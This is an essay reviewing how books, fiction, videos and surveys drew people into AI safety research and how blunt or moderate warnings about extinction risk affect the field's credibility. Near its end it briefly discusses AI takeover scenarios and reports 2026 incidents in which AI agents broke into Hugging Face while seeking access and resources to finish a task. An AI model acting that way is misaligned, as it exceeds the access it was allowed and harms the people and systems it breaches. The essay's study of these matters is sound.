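Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, is part of it, as were many of the university groups.

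Bergal's longer list of common answers contains six authors and one blog, with 106 mentions in total. That is about 8% of the maximum of 1,316 answers that the 329 respondents could have given. The list has no films and doesn't include Stuart Russell. *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out too late for the survey. Bergal counts both among the recent works that have reached a broad audience, but she has no figures for how many researchers they have brought in.

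Bergal's team has an interest in the result, because it funds many of the groups and programmes on the list. It found some respondents through those organisations, and respondents knew who was asking. Bergal acknowledges these problems and warns that the answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022. She thinks more people now come to AI safety directly instead of through effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the field's recent growth to language models, which made people curious about AI in general.

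### How the question changes the answer

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey of 217 people whose careers it expected to do a lot of good, mostly in work on the long-term future. Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they divided the credit among 34 organisations, works and meeting places, giving 60–70% to organisations, 20–30% to books, blogs and other works, and 10–20% to groups and forums. On a measure that also counted conversations with particular people, the share for written and other works fell to about 15%. Even so, the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer each did about as well as the most successful organisations.

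These figures depend a lot on how the survey asked the question. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had named an organisation or work as a top influence in their own words, then chose a different one once they saw the list.

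It can also be unclear whether a book or a friend deserves the credit. Open Philanthropy found that about 36% of respondents first encountered these ideas with some help from another person. If a friend had casually recommended a book and the respondent loved it, Rose usually credited the book. That is reasonable, but crediting the friend instead would change the totals.

The works that introduce people to an idea aren't always the ones that convince them. Only about 4% of respondents first met these ideas in a class at school or university, and Bostrom's work introduced even fewer. Yet his work was among the strongest influences overall, so it probably mattered most to people who had already heard of the subject. Tim Urban's blog *Wait But Why*, which retold Bostrom's argument, was a surprisingly common introduction, though Open Philanthropy hadn't thought to put it on the list.

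### What a book does in a career

*How to become an AI safety researcher* describes how eleven people entered the field. Three of them named *Superintelligence* as especially influential, and three named material from 80,000 Hours. The interviewers warn that the eleven are not a random sample, and that *Superintelligence* was one of the main books on the subject when the interviewees became interested. With so few alternatives, interviewees would have named it often even if it had persuaded only a small share of its readers.

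Alex Turner is the clearest example of someone brought into the field by a book. He read *Superintelligence* in 2017, while doing a PhD in AI on another topic. It convinced him that safety was a big problem, and he changed his topic and supervisor. Two years later, he and his colleagues published their theorem about keeping options open.

Ondrej Bajgar came to AI safety less directly. *Wait But Why*'s popular writing on the danger of AI convinced him that AI would be radically important, so he taught himself machine learning and took a job building AI at IBM. He became worried only later, when he went to AI conferences and saw how little attention people paid to its long-term effects.

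Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that someone gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, in 2015. When she asked what had mattered most, he talked about people he looked up to, grants that made the work financially possible, and MATS, a research training programme. He didn't begin safety research until 2022. The book alone clearly wasn't enough to bring him into the field, though he might not have started without it.

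### The Harry Potter novel

Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* free online between 2010 and 2015. In his version, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry investigates magic by experiment. The novel contains little about AI, but readers who liked the way Harry thinks could find much more of that thinking on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, where people often discussed AI.

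In LessWrong's *2014 Survey Results*, 385 of 1,503 respondents (26%) had come to the site because of Yudkowsky's novel. Only links from other websites had brought more people. Nearly 60% of respondents had read everything published of the novel so far.

Most of these readers did not become AI safety researchers. Only 42 respondents gave AI as their profession. On the question about global catastrophes, 16% picked unfriendly AI and 21% picked an engineered pandemic.

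Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read the novel at 14 and discovered LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At university he still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships changed his mind. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, also read the novel at school. He ranks it fourth among his influences, behind his university group, Ord's book *The Precipice* and a workshop in Berkeley. The novel introduced both of them to a community as teenagers, but it was mostly other people who brought them into the field years later.

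The novel still occasionally has this effect. A newcomer wrote in LessWrong's *Open Thread Autumn 2025* (2025) that they had found the site through the novel and were starting a student group for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Because this is activism rather than research, a survey of researchers would not count it.

In April 2019, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies of the novel to winners of two mathematics olympiads. The Centre for Effective Altruism, whose approval was required, did not approve the grant (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

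### Rob Miles's audience

The same managers recommended $39,000 for Robert Miles, who explains AI safety in YouTube videos. Bergal includes him among the creators whose work has influenced careers, though he wasn't a common answer in her survey.

The other evidence about Miles comes from an early 2021 survey of people interested in AI safety, run by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* gives some of the results, including answers from 89 people in industry and 31 in academia about what would help them. In a comment, one of the organisers guessed from the timing of the responses that half of all respondents had come from Miles's audience.

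If the guess is right, Miles could persuade a good number of viewers to fill in a form about working on AI safety, which suggests his audience is a promising place to recruit. But it doesn't show that his videos made them interested, since people who already care about AI safety are likely to watch videos about it. It also doesn't show how many of them got a job in the field.

### What machine-learning researchers liked

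A work that appeals to a teenager on the internet may not appeal to someone who already builds AI systems. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) tested eight short texts and talks on about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each item, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral.

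The table gives the rankings, from most to least preferred overall. A range means that several items did about equally well.

| Author and subject | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, how future AI may differ from today's | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, what AI researchers think about risk | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, why language researchers should care about safety | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
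| John Schulman, common arguments about alignment | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, myths about AI risk | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano, current alignment research | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, why alignment could be hard | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joseph Carlsmith, risk from power-seeking AI | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Gates and Burns conclude that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by people in their field to philosophical material. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and disliked speculation, philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Carlsmith's talk came last, so an argument can evidently be careful without being popular, even among specialists. However, the participants heard only the first 37 minutes of the talk and didn't read his full report.

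The order at the top is uncertain. Steinhardt's average liking rating was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if the two were equally popular. That calculation assumes the two sets of ratings came from different people, but the same people gave both, so a test that accounts for this might give a clearer answer. The extremes are more reliable, because Steinhardt came first on every question and Carlsmith came last or nearly last.

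The reasons for these preferences are harder to establish. Participants could see who had written each item, and Gates, who ran the study, also gave the talk that ranked second. Everyone read the items in the same order, with Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano one after another in the middle. A commenter pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith were the most direct about extinction, so participants may have objected to the conclusion more than to the philosophy. Steinhardt's posts were the clear favourite even though they defend thought experiments as one way to predict what future systems will do. Readers may have accepted this more easily from someone who also does experiments.

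The study measured whether 28 people approved of the texts, not whether the texts drew them into AI safety research. All 28 could like a text without changing their plans, and *Superintelligence* could persuade one of them to change career, as Turner did, even if it irritated the other 27.

### The people who never joined

Surveys of people in the field can mislead because they leave out anyone a book put off. Rose says that Open Philanthropy's data are mainly about success stories. Suppose two books each reach 1,000 suitable students. The first brings 20 into the field who wouldn't otherwise have joined, but drives away 15 who would have. The second brings in 10 and drives away nobody. A survey of researchers would find twice as many recruits from the first book, even though the first book added only 5 people overall and the second added 10.

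There are hints that some works also put people off. Even among people who had stayed involved, Open Philanthropy found that works and organisations connected with LessWrong's rationalist community tended to get more negative reactions than others. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what mistakes the field had made. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument, being insular, and putting people off with weird or extreme views. But these experts were insiders guessing how outsiders react, and they didn't agree on which mistakes mattered.

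The works may also influence what kind of person joins. *Superintelligence* and the Harry Potter novel suit readers who enjoy long, abstract arguments. In the 2014 LessWrong survey, 87% of respondents were male, half were 26 or younger, and almost a third had practical computing jobs. All eleven people in *How to become an AI safety researcher* had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This is consistent with such works selecting a narrow group, but technical research requires those subjects anyway, and many online forums in 2014 had plenty of young male programmers.

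Works built on experiments with current models might attract more people like Gates and Burns's participants. One of the eleven participants, Ethan Perez, was already doing a PhD in machine learning when a technical paper, *AI Safety via Debate*, drew him further into safety. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. He told Bergal that as language models kept improving, he became convinced the problem was urgent. These are only two cases, and nobody seems to have compared people who came in through thought experiments with those who came in through experiments with current models.

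People may also misremember what influenced them. Open Philanthropy warns that they may remember their earlier views as closer to their present ones than they were. A famous title is also easier to recall than a conversation in a dining hall. Another group has asked 70 people which arguments about AI risk persuaded them, but offered to share the results only privately.

Better data would come from studying people before they choose a career. Researchers could ask a random sample of machine-learning students what they had read and what they thought of it, then contact all of them again a few years later, including those who had lost interest. They could also give a book to a randomly chosen half of a group. The olympiad winners would have suited such a test, but there were far too few of them. An experiment needs roughly 2,300 people in each half to detect a rise from 1% to 2% in the share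 who join the field.

More cheaply, training programmes could ask every applicant what first interested them in AI safety, while the memory is fresh, and later find out what happened to both the people they accepted and the people they turned down. Fellowships now seem to be the usual way for researchers to enter the field, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), but there is little information on how many participants in technical fellowships stay.

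## How popular treatments affect the field's standing

A machine-learning researcher considering applying for a safety fellowship may wonder what colleagues would think. Popular books and films could make extinction risk from AI familiar enough to discuss at work, or they could make it look like science fiction.

### A Terminator in every article

Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American, for *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that every early article on the nonprofit's AI work "had a Terminator in it". She was speaking from memory, but Eden had made the same complaint in 2016. He had helped to edit a 2013 collection of essays on superintelligence, with rebuttals by critics, in which most contributors explicitly rejected the idea of a robot uprising. Some critics still attributed film plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves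 from such stories. One American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites".

Some scientists shared responsibility with journalists and critics. Eden notes that Hawking and other scientists had used films to explain the subject in 2014. Mentioning a film gets readers' attention quickly, but it also gives critics something easy to dismiss.

The association between AI risk and *The Terminator* lasted. Before asking Vice-President JD Vance in 2025 whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control, an interviewer felt the need to make clear that this was "not like the ultimate Skynet scenario". Nate Soares quotes the exchange in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*.

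The Future of Life Institute has responded by paying for different stories, including a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. Such stories may make AI look friendlier, but one in which a machine shares out goods fairly won't teach viewers why a machine might resist being switched off, any more than *The Terminator* does.

### What AI experts have heard of

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that specialists often did not know the basic terms of the published argument about extinction risk, as we would expect if film plots had crowded out that argument even among them. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. The table shows how many had never heard of a term or had only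 heard of it.

| Term | Share with little or no familiarity |
|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data) | 43% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

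The last row is a reason for some caution, because most machine-learning researchers minimise empirical risk all the time, yet 43% of the sample hardly knew the term. Respondents may likewise know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

The experts who knew least about safety were the least worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationship was weaker than Field's conclusion implies. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

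Field suggests that experts are often sceptical because they don't know the research, and that one reason may be a public debate full of cartoonish versions like *The Terminator*. He didn't ask what the experts had watched or read. It is just as plausible that people who already worry about AI go looking for the research.

The safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation. There were only about ten, but they know these terms from their jobs, and they were by far the most worried. Suppose they scored two points higher than everyone else on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and that scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. Given how they answered the question about overstated risks, that difference would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among everyone else.

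Field also tried to change participants' minds. Each read a short text chosen at random. Three were warnings, one of them by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance had been keeping people calm, the warnings should have worried them, but their opinions barely changed. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because five minutes of reading can't teach someone the subject and only 87 people reached this stage. With about 22 readers per text, a comparison between two texts could reliably detect only a difference of at least about one point on a five-point scale.

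The answers suggest that these experts take the subject seriously. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. But experts who find the subject silly may not have answered Field's email.

### Moderate or blunt

For about ten years, wealthy donors to AI safety concentrated on persuading elite institutions. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and many of the people they supported found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. This strategy favours moderate language, which a professor or an official can repeat without embarrassment.

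In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns against "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He says some people used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without enough evidence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei is using the word as a slur and blaming the backlash on people for being too pessimistic. The word does get used loosely. Gizmodo reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI said doomers have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity", but people can expect AI to destroy humanity without having a low opinion of it.

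MIRI takes the opposite view. Soares argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so people who treat extinction as a shameful subject teach others to dismiss it. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too timid, because nobody who really expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that they both saw the defeat as support for what they already believed.

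Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what you believe, which isn't the same as sounding certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and says so has followed his advice. The protest group Stop AI has posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", which that person could not honestly carry.

The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is partly about accuracy. Scott Alexander and Mowshowitz recommend it to general readers although they are less sure of its main claim. Collier understands the temptation to welcome anything that draws attention to the danger, but argues that details matter because different stories of an AI takeover call for different research and policies. The risk of a sudden takeover by a single AI would be a reason to limit even small collections of chips, while a slower takeover by several AIs would leave time to study them and catch them misbehaving. A legislator who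 has learned only that AI might kill everyone can't tell which of these dangers a bill should address, so Collier's point matters more when legislators are choosing between policies than when they first hear about the problem.

### Testing the two strategies

The campaign group ControlAI has come closest to testing whether blunt language puts lawmakers off. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She asked them to support a public statement that AI poses an extinction risk. People had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would back such strong wording, but one in three did. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* later reported that more than 110 UK lawmakers were supporters.

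The prediction that nobody would sign was clearly wrong. But the lawmakers had all agreed to a meeting, and ControlAI didn't offer some of them a milder statement for comparison. A milder statement might have persuaded two in three lawmakers to sign.

García Martínez, too, combined bluntness with outside support. She writes that when an advocate simply says AI poses an extinction risk, the listener asks how, and a policy adviser lacks the authority to make the case alone. So she began with the one-sentence 2023 statement that compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, and showed the lawmakers the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it.

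People sometimes sign statements they do not fully agree with, though. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, heard from 37 early signatories of a different text, the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warned about, and hardly any expected a pause. They had signed mainly to get the attention of companies, regulators and the public. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Respected people may therefore sign a long, dramatic letter without accepting its argument, but a one-sentence statement gives them less to disagree with.

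In the summer of 2025, Soares wrote that if the book's launch went well, there was "a real chance" that politicians, journalists and ordinary people would be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of the year. Early readers had encouraged him. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI who were asked had declined to comment.

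The year ended with little sign of the change. Kraus reviewed the book that December for the legal website Lawfare and disputed its premises without mocking them, a modest gain in respectability. But according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider in September 2026, the doomers had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Soares had claimed only that the change had a real chance of happening, so he wasn't exactly wrong, but blunt language had not worked as fast as he hoped.

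Alarm can also damage the field's reputation in ways that have little to do with persuading officials. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that a 20-year-old man faced charges of firebombing Sam Altman's house. He had a manifesto that named AI executives as targets. The crime makes the industry's critics easier to portray as a threat, though it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

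### What a missed date costs

Yudkowsky's critics often bring up his old forecasts. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 forum post, collects several. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it, and that humanity would probably not survive unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

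*The Guardian*'s review of his book turned his guess about nanotechnology into a claim that the technology would destroy humanity by 2010. He had given 2010 as a guess about when the technology would arrive. The review dropped his uncertainty, as many retellings of the AI argument do, though the original guess was still badly wrong.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, readers should lose more trust in a forecaster who was more confident it would. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a disaster some probability of happening by a given date, and the other gives it 1%. If the date passes without the disaster and the reader has no other evidence, the first forecaster's share of the trust should fall from 50% to the figure in the second column.

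| Probability the first forecaster gave | Share of trust after the miss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 45% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that Shlegeris obscured the threat with dry qualifiers and prefers the clarity of the Stop AI posters. But if November 2027 is uneventful, Shlegeris will lose very little credibility, while someone who had announced that everyone would be dead by then would lose nearly all of theirs.

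A missed date counts against an argument only if the argument implied the date. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods. Nobody has built one, so years without a catastrophe neither refute nor confirm the claim. Even Palladium, which is suspicious of technological apocalypses in general, accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

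A mistake about how AI would develop is more serious than a mistake about timing. In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement whose program would become able to rewrite itself with little computing power. AI has instead needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. This counts directly against the assumption that a dangerous AI needs little hardware. The case for the book's eight-chip limit also rests partly on that assumption.

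The forum post is not a fair sample of Yudkowsky's forecasts. Its author calls the examples cherry-picked, acknowledges how young Yudkowsky was and notes that Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003. The more lasting complaint is that, as far as the author knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these failed forecasts into account. Kokotajlo and Lifland have graded their own forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor have listed their mistakes, which gives readers a better reason to trust them in future.

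### Incidents and insiders

The extinction argument gained a much wider hearing in the summer of 2026, when a real event lent it support. Bloomberg dates the doomers' return to public attention from late July, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had been on sale for ten months. If the book had been the main cause, the renewed attention should have begun the previous autumn.

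Warnings from company staff show a similar pattern. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's nearly identical post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post, when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. The argument had hardly changed by September, but the incidents had happened, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to support ways of pacing development.

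Other specialists then backed Coxon in public, so critics could no longer say that only outsiders and novelists talked this way. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying because of superintelligence at about 50%, according to Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*.

Politicians' language changed too. In January 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk about "killer robots annihilating humanity", in a conversation Soares describes as rather dismissive. In September 2026, Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The book came out between the two remarks, but so did the news of the break-ins. When Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, he cited the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

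Lichtenberg points out that most Americans had turned against new data centres by the spring of 2026, so Coxon was also addressing people who already distrusted the industry. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that he was right.

Popular works may still have helped people interpret the break-in. Someone who knows the argument would notice that the agents were seeking access and resources to finish a task, which others could mistake for an ordinary hack. This is plausible but untested. The moderate strategy probably contributed too, since warnings from inside a company or government institute depend on worried people taking jobs there, though the insiders made their greatest impression when they stopped being moderate.

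*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10%, many people took his statement for a communications blunder or for marketing before Anthropic sold shares. Axios adds that researchers can use a figure like 10% to express enormous uncertainty, but the public hears it as a safety alarm, as passengers would if Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

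The writer Mark O'Connell, who interviewed people worried about AI a decade ago and didn't believe them, now says their ideas are "no longer remotely fringe". Some audiences are still unconvinced. Wennerberg recently went to a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry who has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline". The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people worried about extinction and people protesting against data centres had so little to do with one another.
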